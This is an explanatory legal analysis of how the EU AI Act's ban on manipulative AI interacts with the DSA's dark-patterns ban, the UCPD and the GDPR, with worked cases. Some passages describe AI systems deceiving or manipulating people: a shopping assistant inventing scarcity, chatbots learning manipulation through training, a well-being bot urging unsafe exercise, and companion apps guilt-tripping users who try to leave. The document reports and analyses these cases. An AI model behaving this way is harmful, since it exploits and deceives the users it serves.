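# How the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI interacts with the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns

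## What does each law forbid, and whom does it bind?

A dark pattern, or deceptive design, is an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. European Union (EU) law restricts dark patterns through several laws rather than a single rule. These laws have different purposes, and one design can fall under several of them. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) bans unfair practices by traders towards consumers, online and offline. The Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) bans deceptive interfaces on online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into significant harm. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to handle personal data fairly.

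Suppose an online marketplace adds an AI shopping assistant to its site. When a customer hesitates over a €900 sofa, the assistant writes that only one is left and that two other people have it in their baskets. The warehouse actually holds three hundred, and nobody else is looking at the sofa. The customer buys it. A trader has misled a consumer to close a sale, which is the main kind of conduct the UCPD forbids. A platform has also run its interface deceptively, so the DSA may apply. The AI Act is relevant too, because an AI system has used a deceptive technique on a person, but a hasty sofa purchase probably falls far short of the significant harm the Act's ban requires.

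Small changes in the facts can change which laws apply. The DSA rule does not apply if the shop sells only its own goods from its own website, because it is then not an online platform. The AI Act does not apply if a programmer typed "only one left" into the page as fixed text, because there is then no AI system. The UCPD applies with or without these changes.

### The AI Act manipulation ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits placing a manipulative AI system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. The ban applies only if all of the following conditions are met. The system must deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Those techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, so that they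 make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause, or be "reasonably likely to cause", significant harm. The quotations are from the wording in force, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act after its July 2026 revision.

The AI Act's ban binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the sofa case, the software company that sells the assistant is the provider and the marketplace is the deployer. A marketplace that built the assistant for itself would be both. The Act does not define "use". According to *Prohibited practices*,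 an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the European Commission takes the word to cover any time after a system's release.

The AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place systems on the EU market, and to providers and deployers outside the EU whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A free and open-source licence does not exempt a system that falls under Article 5. The Act does not cover research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

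The AI Act's ban protects "a person or a group of persons", who need not be consumers or even users of the system. It protects employees and voters as well as shoppers, and it can apply when the harm falls on someone other than the person the system manipulated.

This reach came out of a long negotiation. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered only subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, illustrated the ban with a toy whose voice assistant talks a child into dangerous behaviour (Law Society of Ireland, *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems*, 2021). *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Uuk, 2022), written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called for removing the subliminal limit and adding harm to society to the harms covered. *EU’s AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*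 (Grady, 2022) argued that even the narrow version was unnecessary, because other legal safeguards existed and the fear of technological mind control was unfounded.

Parliament sided with those who wanted a broader ban. It adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, traces several features of the final text to this stage. The ban was extended from subliminal techniques to manipulative and deceptive ones, from individuals to groups, and to financial and economic harm. The final text also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour even if that is not their purpose, which the proposal had required.

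The final text covers far more techniques than the 2021 draft, but it sets a higher threshold for each. The draft required harm, while the final text requires *significant* harm and an *appreciable* impairment of the ability to decide. Uuk had also asked for the ban to cover harm to society at large, but the final wording mentions only harm to persons and groups.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 revision did not change its wording but added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

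### The status of the Guidelines

Much of what lawyers say about the ban comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the Guidelines), which rank below the AI Act itself. The Commission approved their content and published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. The title page refers to a "draft Communication" because the Commission was then approving the content of a text. Versions in all official EU languages have been available since 29 July 2025.

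The July text does not appear to differ in substance from the February one. The Commission lists the translations beside the English version on its page and announces no revision, and the Bundesnetzagentur treats the July date only as the date of the language versions.

The Guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They still have considerable practical weight. The Bundesnetzagentur, for example, bases its whole overview of the prohibitions on them, and a company that departs from the Commission's reading does so at its own risk.

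### The DSA dark-patterns ban

Article 25(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) prohibits deceptive and manipulative interfaces on online platforms. It covers how providers "design, organise or operate" these interfaces, and it also applies if an interface "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" users' ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban does not mention AI, and it applies even if no one is harmed.

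The DSA does not define "design", "organise" or "operate". On a natural reading, designing concerns the look and layout of a page, organising concerns the order of choices and steps, and operating concerns what the interface does once it is live. Operating matters most for an AI assistant, because no designer wrote its sentences in advance. "Online interface" covers any software, including websites, parts of websites and apps, so the sofa assistant is part of the marketplace's interface.

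Recital 67, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, describes dark patterns as practices that distort or impair autonomous and informed choice "either on purpose or in effect". On this account, intent is unnecessary. Its examples include giving visual prominence to the option that suits the platform and making default settings very difficult to change. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) takes a different view of dark patterns in general: words such as "manipulation" and "tricking" imply a conscious decision by the trader, which is difficult to prove. For online platforms, the recital is the better guide because it addresses intent directly. Under the recital, legitimate practices that comply with EU law, for example in advertising, are not in themselves dark patterns, and platforms remain free to offer their users new services.

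Article 25(3) mentions three specific practices:

- giving more prominence to certain choices when asking for a decision;
- asking again for a choice that the user has already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with the user's experience;
- making a service harder to leave than to join.

The listed practices are subjects on which the Commission "may issue guidelines", and each is banned only if it meets the test in Article 25(1). Osborne Clarke noted that the Commission had issued no such guidelines by July 2025.

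The DSA's ban on dark patterns binds only *online platforms*, meaning hosting services, such as social networks and marketplaces, that store information at a user's request and also disseminate it to the public. A newspaper's comments section can fall outside the definition because it is a minor feature of another service. So can a group in which a person decides whom to admit, because information posted there does not reach the public. Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or balance-sheet total. A platform that outgrows this status keeps the exemption for twelve months. Very large platforms are not exempt, whatever the size of the company. Neither the AI Act's manipulation ban nor the UCPD has a comparable exemption.

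The DSA's ban protects "recipients of the service", which can be companies or individuals. If a business-to-business marketplace tricks a wholesaler into a more expensive listing, the wholesaler can rely on Article 25 even though it is not a consumer. Such cases matter because Article 25(2) excludes practices covered by the GDPR or the UCPD, and the UCPD applies only to practices aimed at consumers.

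Search engines appear to fall outside Article 25. The DSA defines them separately from platforms, as services that search "in principle, all websites", and the legislature named both where it wanted a duty to cover both. For example, Article 24(2), on publishing user numbers, applies to each "online platform or online search engine", whereas Article 25 refers only to platforms. This conclusion rests on the wording, which is fairly clear.

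This point gained some practical importance on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had classed Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms and ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI must therefore assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. Recital 83 of the Digital Services Act connects such risks with interface design that may stimulate behavioural addiction, so the assessment can cover manipulative design. But a duty to manage risks is weaker than a ban on such design.

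The designation also doesn't settle how the DSA treats ChatGPT's chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search are only some of its users there, and that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. Even then, the chat function would not be an online platform, because a platform must disseminate information to the public at a user's request, and a stand-alone chatbot answers only the person using it. A service where users post chatbot characters for everyone to try is a harder case, and the answer would depend largely on whether the public gallery is a minor feature. For ordinary chatbots, the main relevant rules are the AI Act and the UCPD.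 The Bundesnetzagentur includes chatbots that promote self-harm among its examples of prohibited manipulation.

### The UCPD and the GDPR's fairness principle

The UCPD is the oldest of these laws and, for sales to consumers, the widest. It is a directive, so it binds traders through the national laws that implement it. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, whatever the size of the business. The Commission confirms in its notice on the UCPD, quoted by Osborne Clarke, that the directive applies to dark patterns in dealings between businesses and consumers. The Digital Fairness Act, a Commission initiative that also addresses dark patterns, is not yet law.

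Annex I of the directive blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, whatever their effect. One entry is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to force an immediate decision. Articles 6 and 7 ban misleading practices, whether the trader gives false or deceptive information or leaves out what the consumer needs to know. An invented stock count clearly falls under this ban, since traders may not mislead consumers about a product's availability. Articles 8 and 9 ban aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. The general clause, Article 5, prohibits any practice that is contrary to professional diligence (roughly, the care and honesty one may expect of a trader in the field) and that materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer.

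Apart from the blacklist, the law covers only practices that can affect a *transactional decision*, which is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for or keep a product, or whether to exercise a contractual right over it. Deciding to do nothing counts, so the law can cover a cancellation page that wears subscribers down until they give up. Decisions about whom to vote for are excluded.

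The UCPD judges a practice by its effect on the *average consumer*, whom EU law presumes to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The test is objective, so an authority need not prove that a particular buyer was deceived. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that it is enough if the practice was likely to influence an average consumer's transactional decision. The Forum also notes that this standard fits personalised AI poorly, because a system may tailor a message to one person's fears that might not sway the average consumer. The directive partly addresses this problem. Where a practice targets a particular group, or foreseeably distorts the behaviour of an especially vulnerable one, the test uses the average member of that group. It is doubtful, however, that a group can consist of one person. The AI Act's manipulation ban refers simply to "a person", so it covers individually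 tailored messages more easily, although the Forum finds its notion of material distortion otherwise similar to the UCPD's.

Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires every organisation that decides how to process personal data to process it fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of EU data protection authorities, regards dark patterns as breaches of this principle. A familiar example is a cookie banner that hides the refusal button.

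| | AI Act manipulation ban | DSA dark-patterns ban | UCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Providers of online platforms, except micro and small firms | Traders of any size |
| Whom it protects | Any person or group | Users of the platform, including businesses | Consumers |
| Which decisions count | Any informed decision | Any free and informed decision by a user | Transactional decisions |
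| Must there be harm? | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No | No: a likely effect on the average consumer's decision is enough, and blacklisted practices need no proof of effect |

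## When does a dark pattern become a prohibited AI practice?

A dark pattern falls under the AI Act's manipulation ban only if an AI system deploys it and it is at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm. At the end of the Guidelines' chapter on manipulation, the European Commission describes Article 25 DSA as a ban on dark patterns that mislead or coerce users into actions they may not really intend. It writes that such patterns are "an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques" under the AI Act "when they are likely to cause significant harms".

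The advocacy group CAIDP Europe had asked the Commission to recognise dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Commission did so only where significant harm is likely. This wording is imprecise, because elsewhere in the chapter harm is a separate condition, not part of what makes something a technique. On either reading, the ban does not cover a dark pattern that is unlikely to cause significant harm.

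BusinessWorld's news report on the launch, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, gives the more concrete example of AI-enabled dark patterns "designed to manipulate users into making substantial financial commitments". That example does not come from the Guidelines, and a large purchase is not necessarily harmful.

The Commission says a practice must meet four conditions to fall under the ban: an AI system on the market or in use; a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique; material distortion of behaviour; and significant harm. A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition, which fairly describes how the Commission uses it.

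### An AI system must deploy the pattern

A fixed page layout can breach Article 25 DSA but not the AI Act's manipulation ban, because the layout uses no AI system.

The Commission reads the rest of this condition broadly. A company places a system on the market even if it only gives access through the cloud or a programming interface. Using a system includes building it into a larger service and misusing it, even in ways the provider could not have foreseen. A deployer therefore cannot escape the ban by pointing to the provider's terms of use. The Commission gives the example of another Article 5 ban, on using AI to infer workers' emotions, which applies to an employer even if the provider's contract already forbids that use.

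Article 25 DSA makes only the platform responsible for its interface. Under the AI Act, the supplier of the system may also be liable, and an authority can act before any user has encountered the dark pattern. The Commission wants each company's responsibility to reflect its control over the system and its ability to prevent the harm.

### Which techniques count

The Act does not define any of the techniques it names. When the draft ban covered only subliminal techniques, *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) showed how much its scope depended on the definition of "subliminal". In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak for the person to notice. Under this definition, the ban would have missed most dark patterns, because people can see the interface. Ethicists and legal scholars worried that such a reading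 was too narrow, while industry worried about the cost of a broad one. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, proposed a broader definition based on whether people are aware of the influence, of how it works and of its effect on their decisions.

The Commission's reading is very close to that proposal. It covers influence where the person "remains unaware of such influence, how it works, or its effects" on their decisions. Two of its examples are familiar from research on dark patterns. In "misdirection", a system draws attention to some content so that the person overlooks the rest, which resembles the practice described in Article 25(3) DSA of giving certain choices more prominence. In "temporal manipulation", a system alters people's sense of time and makes them impatient.

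According to the Commission, manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. Examples include background sounds or images that increase anxiety, and highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. Recital 29 of the Act extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Telling users that they are talking to an AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that the system may still deceive or manipulate them.

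Most dark patterns would probably fit one of these descriptions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the recitals of the AI Act and the DSA describe the problem in similar terms, as deceiving or nudging people in ways that impair their autonomy and free choice. But Article 25 DSA also covers an interface that "otherwise" distorts or impairs users' decisions, so an authority does not have to identify a particular technique. The AI Act has no such catch-all. Neither law defines manipulation, and according to *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), no other EU law dealing with dark patterns does either.

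### Can a technique be purposeful if nobody intended it?

The ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, which suggests that someone must intend the manipulation. But it also applies where a system only has the effect of distorting behaviour. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act: Large Language Model Chatbots and the Danger of Mirrors*, calls purposeful manipulation "an exceptionally high bar". If "purposefully" requires human intent, the ban would not cover a system that learned a manipulative technique in training without anyone intending it to.

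In the Commission's view, a technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Nobody has to intend harm, or even manipulation. The Commission calls intent to distort behaviour "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition". A system may learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of manipulation. It may also learn this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, if people rate manipulative answers highly. The Commission argues that a system can itself deploy manipulative techniques, because Article 5 prohibits AI systems that deploy them. It also relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, under which a system may pursue implicit objectives that nobody programmed.

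The Commission is clearly right that the distortion need not be intended, because the Act itself mentions effect. Its reading of "purposefully" is more open to challenge. The words "or the effect" describe the distortion, not the technique, and if a technique can be purposefully manipulative without anyone intending it to be, the word "purposefully" adds little.

The ban does not cover manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Likewise, a generative system that incidentally produces false statements may not be deceptive, especially if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The inquiry thus shifts from what the provider wanted to what it did to prevent harm, which resembles a negligence test. Krook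 reaches a similar conclusion by reading intention in the Act as reasonable foreseeability, but cites the European Parliament's draft recital instead of the final one.

It is also unclear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques. The Commission lists these techniques without that word and accepts that the effect of deceiving people is enough. On that view, a dark pattern that misinforms people is easier to prohibit than one that only pressures them. The DSA largely avoids this problem because its recital on dark patterns covers effects as well as purposes.

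### What is material distortion?

The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission interprets this as a substantial reduction in that ability, so a minor influence is not enough. To make an informed decision, a person must know the options, their risks and benefits, and possibly how the AI system is affecting their behaviour. Article 25 DSA does not mention an *appreciable* impairment, and it does not require the user to have made a decision they would not otherwise have made.

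*Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* (Pappalardo, 2025) traces that last phrase to consumer law, where Articles 6 and 8 of the UCPD use almost the same words about misleading and aggressive practices. The Commission calls the UCPD a "valid source of inspiration" and borrows two things from it.

To meet the standard of proof, a practice need only be capable of changing behaviour. The Commission applies this standard to the AI Act, provided that an objective assessment of the circumstances and the available science supports this finding. It also cites a 2013 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that even accurate information may mislead, depending on how a trader presents it. This partly addresses a concern raised in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on regulating false and misleading AI output, that a chatbot can use emphasis or tone to steer users, for instance towards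 an advertised product, without making a false statement.

The Commission also borrows its benchmark from the UCPD, which it justifies by the Act's aim of complementing that directive. An authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average individual in the targeted group. The Court held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions, so the many dark patterns that exploit such biases may also impair those of the average individual.

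Where the average is hard to apply, an authority may instead examine the effect on specific individuals. The Commission gives highly personalised manipulation and harm to particular vulnerable groups as reasons to do this. It relies on the Act's wording, which mentions the behaviour of "a person" as well as of groups. An experiment described in *Beyond Accuracy* provides some evidence that tailoring works. GPT-4 tailored its arguments to individuals and was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of cases.

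Some of this will be hard to prove. For example, the Commission includes influence on how people form their opinions and values, a criterion the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective.

### What counts as significant harm?

Most dark patterns probably do not meet this condition. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* lists at least seven EU laws that address dark patterns and distinguishes the AI Act from the others by its explicit limit to significant harm. Article 25 DSA does not require any harm.

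The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and notes that these often occur together. Addictive design, for example, may cause anxiety and depression, which may then lead to insomnia. The Act does not say when harm becomes significant, so the Commission derives five factors by analogy with other EU laws, citing two Court judgments that concern nature conservation:

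- **Severity:** how serious the harm is, including any combination of different harms.
- **Context and cumulative effects:** the person's existing situation, and what repeated acts add up to.
- **Scale and intensity:** how strong the effects are and how many people they reach.
- **Vulnerability:** harm that is minor for most people may be significant for children, older people or people with disabilities.
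- **Duration and reversibility:** lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies, while brief and reversible harm may not, unless it happens often.

Scale is the difficult factor for dark patterns, which often cause small losses to many people. The number of victims counts towards whether harm is significant, but the Commission also writes that the individual effects should always be "material and significant in each case". Together, these statements suggest that scale can aggravate a harm that already matters to each person, but cannot make many people's trivial losses significant. Repeated losses to the same person can add up to significant harm, because cumulative effects count.

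The Commission's guidance is clearest on physical harm. Serious injury and self-harm encouraged by a chatbot count as significant, while bruises and temporary discomfort generally do not. The guidance is least helpful on financial harm, which many dark patterns cause. It gives no amount, and its example of a chatbot offering fraudulent products that cause "significant financial harms" doesn't explain what makes a financial harm significant.

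A practice can also have serious consequences without causing significant harm in this sense. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers a significant effect a broader notion than significant harm. It suggests that profiling voters to target them with political messages could meet the GDPR's standard but not the AI Act's.

### The causal link

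The Commission uses the example of a well-being chatbot designed to help people live healthily to explain the link. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water. They follow advice they would otherwise have ignored, which makes a heart attack or another serious health problem reasonably likely. The ban applies even though the provider did not intend the harm, because the provider took no appropriate measures to prevent it.

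An authority must show that the harm is reasonably likely, but not that it has already happened. The Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it. If a user becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider could not have known about, the causal link is not established. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion on causation, but does not say which side this would favour. Under Article 25 DSA, by contrast, an authority only has to link the interface to its effect on users' choices.

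### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as being open about its aims, giving relevant and accurate information, and leaving people free to weigh it. An example is a system that recommends products through a transparent algorithm and gives users controls. Manipulation is mostly covert, as when a system secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Consent can also make a difference, so a language-learning system may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and its users freely agree.

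Under one of the Commission's criteria, persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This fits ordinary commerce badly, because plenty of lawful advertising mainly serves the advertiser. Recital 29 removes some of the doubt, since it does not treat common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising as harmful manipulation "in themselves".

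### Is compliance with other laws a defence?

The Commission also writes that compliance with other laws will "in many cases" reduce the risk of harm and indicate that a practice is not purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It adds that practices that follow the laws on transparency, fairness and autonomy are "more likely not to be prohibited". For personalised advertising, it mentions the GDPR, consumer law and the DSA.

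These are statements of probability, so compliance counts as evidence but does not provide a safe harbour (a rule that protects anyone who satisfies its terms). Article 5(1)(a) does not exempt a practice just because another law allows it.

Whether compliance with another law is good evidence of compliance with the AI Act's ban depends on what that law tested. If an authority has examined an interface under Article 25 DSA and found that it neither deceives users nor distorts their choices, it is unlikely to contain a manipulative technique under the AI Act. But if Article 25 does not bind a company, such as a very small platform, the absence of a breach is not evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Valid consent under the GDPR means that people agreed to a use of their data, which is little evidence of whether a chatbot's advice is dangerous. And a message may comply with the UCPD because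 it would not sway the average consumer, yet still manipulate the one person for whom a system wrote it.

The Future of Privacy Forum argues that a very large platform that has already assessed its systemic risks under the DSA and its data processing under the GDPR will find it easier to spot AI systems that may fall under the AI Act's ban. This is a good reason to do the assessments properly, but they do not determine whether a system is prohibited.

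### Is the threshold too high?

Krook asks whether the ban would cover the case of a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blames the chatbot. Krook considers the case an almost textbook example of AI manipulation but doubts that the ban would apply. The man was already in despair, so it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. The company also presumably wanted to hold its users' attention, and a user's death does not serve that aim.

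The Commission's reading makes several of these obstacles easier to overcome. Under it, the chatbot need not be the only cause of the harm, and an authority can ask whether the system is reasonably likely to harm its users without having to prove what caused a particular death. The Commission also gives incitement to suicide as an example of significant physical harm. Krook's objection is therefore stronger for subtler manipulation, where the harm builds up slowly and has many other possible causes.

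Others feared the ban would catch too much. In the European Commission's *Relazione feedback consultazione Commissione UE su pratiche vietate* (2025), the think tank CEPS summarised the consultation behind the Guidelines. Many respondents found "significant harm" and "materially distorting" vague, and many wanted nudging and targeted marketing to remain lawful where they cause no significant harm. Some warned that reading "reasonably likely" broadly could lead to overregulation. Asked whether they knew of an AI system that met every element of the manipulation ban, 26.4% said yes, 34.7% said no and the rest did not answer. Respondents' examples included deepfake scams, bots that sway public opinion and social media algorithms. Since respondents found the terms unclear, these figures are weak evidence of how many systems the ban covers.

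The Commission gives reasons for both a broad and a narrow reading of the ban. It says the ban protects human dignity and autonomy, and infers from the Act's aim of "a high level of protection" that authorities should also consider indirect and systemic harm. But it wants all the prohibitions in Article 5 interpreted narrowly, because violations interfere most with the freedoms of others and attract the Act's highest fines. The fines are a sound reason for a narrow reading, since companies that face them need to know in advance what the law forbids. The interference with freedom instead supports a broad reading, because the case for prohibiting a practice grows stronger the more it interferes with people's freedom.

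The Commission reads the technique and distortion conditions broadly and relies on the harm condition to keep the ban narrow. It argues that other EU law still covers manipulation that causes less than significant harm. This argument is reasonable for dark patterns in online shops and on large platforms, where consumer law and the DSA apply without requiring significant harm. It is weaker when someone uses a stand-alone chatbot to manipulate people into decisions unrelated to buying, because the DSA ban and the UCPD do not apply there, and the GDPR helps only if the problem lies in the use of personal data.

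## Which law applies when several cover the same practice?

The AI Act's manipulation ban can apply alongside any of the other laws, but the DSA's dark-patterns ban often does not apply, because under Article 25(2) DSA it "shall not apply to practices covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR. This exception does not mention the AI Act, which the EU adopted only in 2024. So if a platform manipulates people with an AI system, the AI Act does not displace the DSA ban, but consumer or data protection law may.

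The AI Act has no such exclusion. Under Article 5(8), its prohibitions do not affect any prohibition in other EU law that an AI practice infringes. Article 2(9) preserves the rules on consumer protection and product safety, and Article 2(7) preserves the GDPR. Article 2(5) preserves the DSA's rules on when online intermediaries are liable for their users' content. Article 25 DSA is not one of those rules, but Article 5(8) is worded generally enough to cover it. Recital 29 describes the manipulation ban as complementary to the UCPD. In the Guidelines, the European Commission also treats the laws as applying together.

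The AI Act's ban also applies alongside the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). Under Article 3(4) of the UCPD, more specific EU rules prevail if they conflict with the directive. The Court of Justice finds a conflict only where the other rule imposes obligations incompatible with the directive and leaves the trader no discretion. The AI Act's ban creates no such conflict, because a trader can comply with both laws by not manipulating anyone.

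### What does "covered by" mean?

The DSA does not define when the UCPD "covers" a practice, and lawyers read the word in two ways. On the *scope reading*, the UCPD covers every commercial practice aimed at consumers, whether fair or unfair. The DSA ban would then almost never protect consumers, because a platform's interface is usually part of how it does business with them. On the *breach reading*, the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, so the DSA ban could still apply to an interface that is fair under the UCPD but manipulative under Article 25.

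The breach reading has some support in the UCPD, whose Article 3(1) applies the directive to "unfair" commercial practices. It also fits the DSA's stated aim of protecting consumers, and it avoids the odd result of giving a platform's business users a protection that its consumers lack. But it would also, oddly, let a platform under investigation for breaching the DSA defend itself by arguing that it had broken consumer law. Consumers would gain little, since the UCPD's general clause is so broad that few manipulative interfaces would comply with it.

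The scope reading seems stronger on the wording alone. An authority has to apply the UCPD to a practice before it can find the practice fair, and in ordinary language a law covers whatever it applies to. But the breach reading fits the DSA's purpose better. Only the Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

In a 2025 report on how the DSA fits with other EU laws, the Commission acknowledged that uncertainty about which dark patterns fall outside the UCPD causes practical problems for enforcement. It described the DSA as a complementary safety net for practices outside the UCPD, and wrote that the UCPD's general principles are difficult to apply to complex, "dynamic" dark patterns, which Article 25 might cover. The Commission also saw a possible role for the DSA in small in-game purchases by minors and in "pay or ok" models, where users must either pay or accept the use of their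 data, although the UCPD and the GDPR appear to cover both.

In December 2025, in its first decision under Article 25, the Commission found that X's blue checkmark was deceptive because the badge suggested a verified identity, although anyone could buy one without an identity check. The Commission did not discuss whether the UCPD covered the practice. It could have argued that the UCPD did not apply because the badge mainly deceived people deciding whose posts to trust, which is not obviously a transactional decision.

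The carve-out is one of four weaknesses in Article 25. The ban also binds only online platforms, and its key terms are vague. Article 25 doesn't specify whether to judge a practice by its effect on the average user, and it has no case law comparable to the more than seventy judgments in which the Court has interpreted the UCPD. The Commission can clarify Article 25 only through non-binding guidelines, while changing the UCPD's blacklist requires the full legislative process.

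Repealing the carve-out in Article 25(2) would remove the uncertainty about it and let the DSA ban apply alongside other laws, as the AI Act's ban does. The EU's other rules on dark patterns, such as those in the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act, have no similar carve-out.

### How often do the AI Act and DSA bans overlap?

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the AI Act and the DSA both apply in only a limited number of cases, because Article 25 DSA applies only where the GDPR does not. The conclusion is right for Article 25, but the Forum discusses only the exclusion for practices covered by the GDPR. Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the UCPD, which removes many more cases, including those that involve no personal data.

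The GDPR still matters a great deal for AI, because a system that tailors its messages to a person usually processes that person's data. Data protection authorities have already applied the GDPR to interface design. According to the Forum, the Irish regulator and the European Data Protection Board found that TikTok had treated children unfairly by nudging them towards public-by-default settings. TikTok's challenge to these findings is pending before the Court of Justice.

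The AI Act ban and Article 25 DSA can therefore overlap mainly when a platform manipulates its business users, or when it manipulates consumers into non-transactional decisions, such as how to vote. In both cases, they do not overlap if the GDPR covers the practice.

The DSA's other duties have no such carve-out. The Forum considers, for example, that both laws would apply to bots and deepfakes that spread information online to persuade older or poorer people to buy high-profit financial products. The DSA could plausibly apply through the duty of very large platforms to manage systemic risks. Article 25 itself would probably not apply, because the UCPD covers selling financial products to consumers and the bots may not belong to the platform.

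### Three cases

The Future of Privacy Forum says the UCPD would not cover the surgeon. The other outcomes below are inferences from the legal texts.

| | False countdown shown to consumers | Companion chatbot that guilt-trips users | AI tool that manipulates a surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act manipulation ban | Usually no, because the harm is too small | Only if significant harm is reasonably likely | Yes, if serious injury to patients is reasonably likely |
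| DSA dark-patterns ban | No, because of the carve-out | No, because the app is not an online platform | No, because the tool is not an online platform |
| UCPD | Yes, as a blacklisted practice | Probably | No |
| GDPR | Probably, if the system uses shoppers' data | Possibly, if the app uses personal data to tailor its appeals | Only if the problem lies in the use of personal data |

A marketplace shows a timer beside its offers, and an AI system learns from each shopper's browsing how long the timer should run to make that person buy. When it reaches zero, the offer continues. The UCPD blacklists such false claims that an offer is about to end. The DSA ban does not apply under either reading of the carve-out, because the practice both falls within the UCPD's scope and breaches it. Using people's browsing data to find out how best to rush them is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's fairness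 principle.

The timer fits what the Commission calls temporal manipulation, and the AI system deploys this technique by choosing the timer's length. But an unnecessary purchase is rarely a significant harm under the AI Act. The harm could be significant if the marketplace offered expensive loans, or if the system kept targeting the same compulsive buyers until their losses became serious.

The result also depends on whether the buyer who sees the timer is a consumer. The UCPD does not protect a company buying office chairs on the same marketplace, so the DSA ban would apply to that sale unless the GDPR covers the practice.

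*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In more than a third of the farewells, the chatbot replied with an emotionally manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. The researchers then tested such messages in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made participants feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app.

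The UCPD probably applies to such an app. Continuing to use a service is a transactional decision on the accepted interpretation. A guilt-trip that keeps people in a chat they wanted to leave may be aggressive or contrary to professional diligence. The DSA ban does not apply to a stand-alone chatbot, so the carve-out makes no difference.

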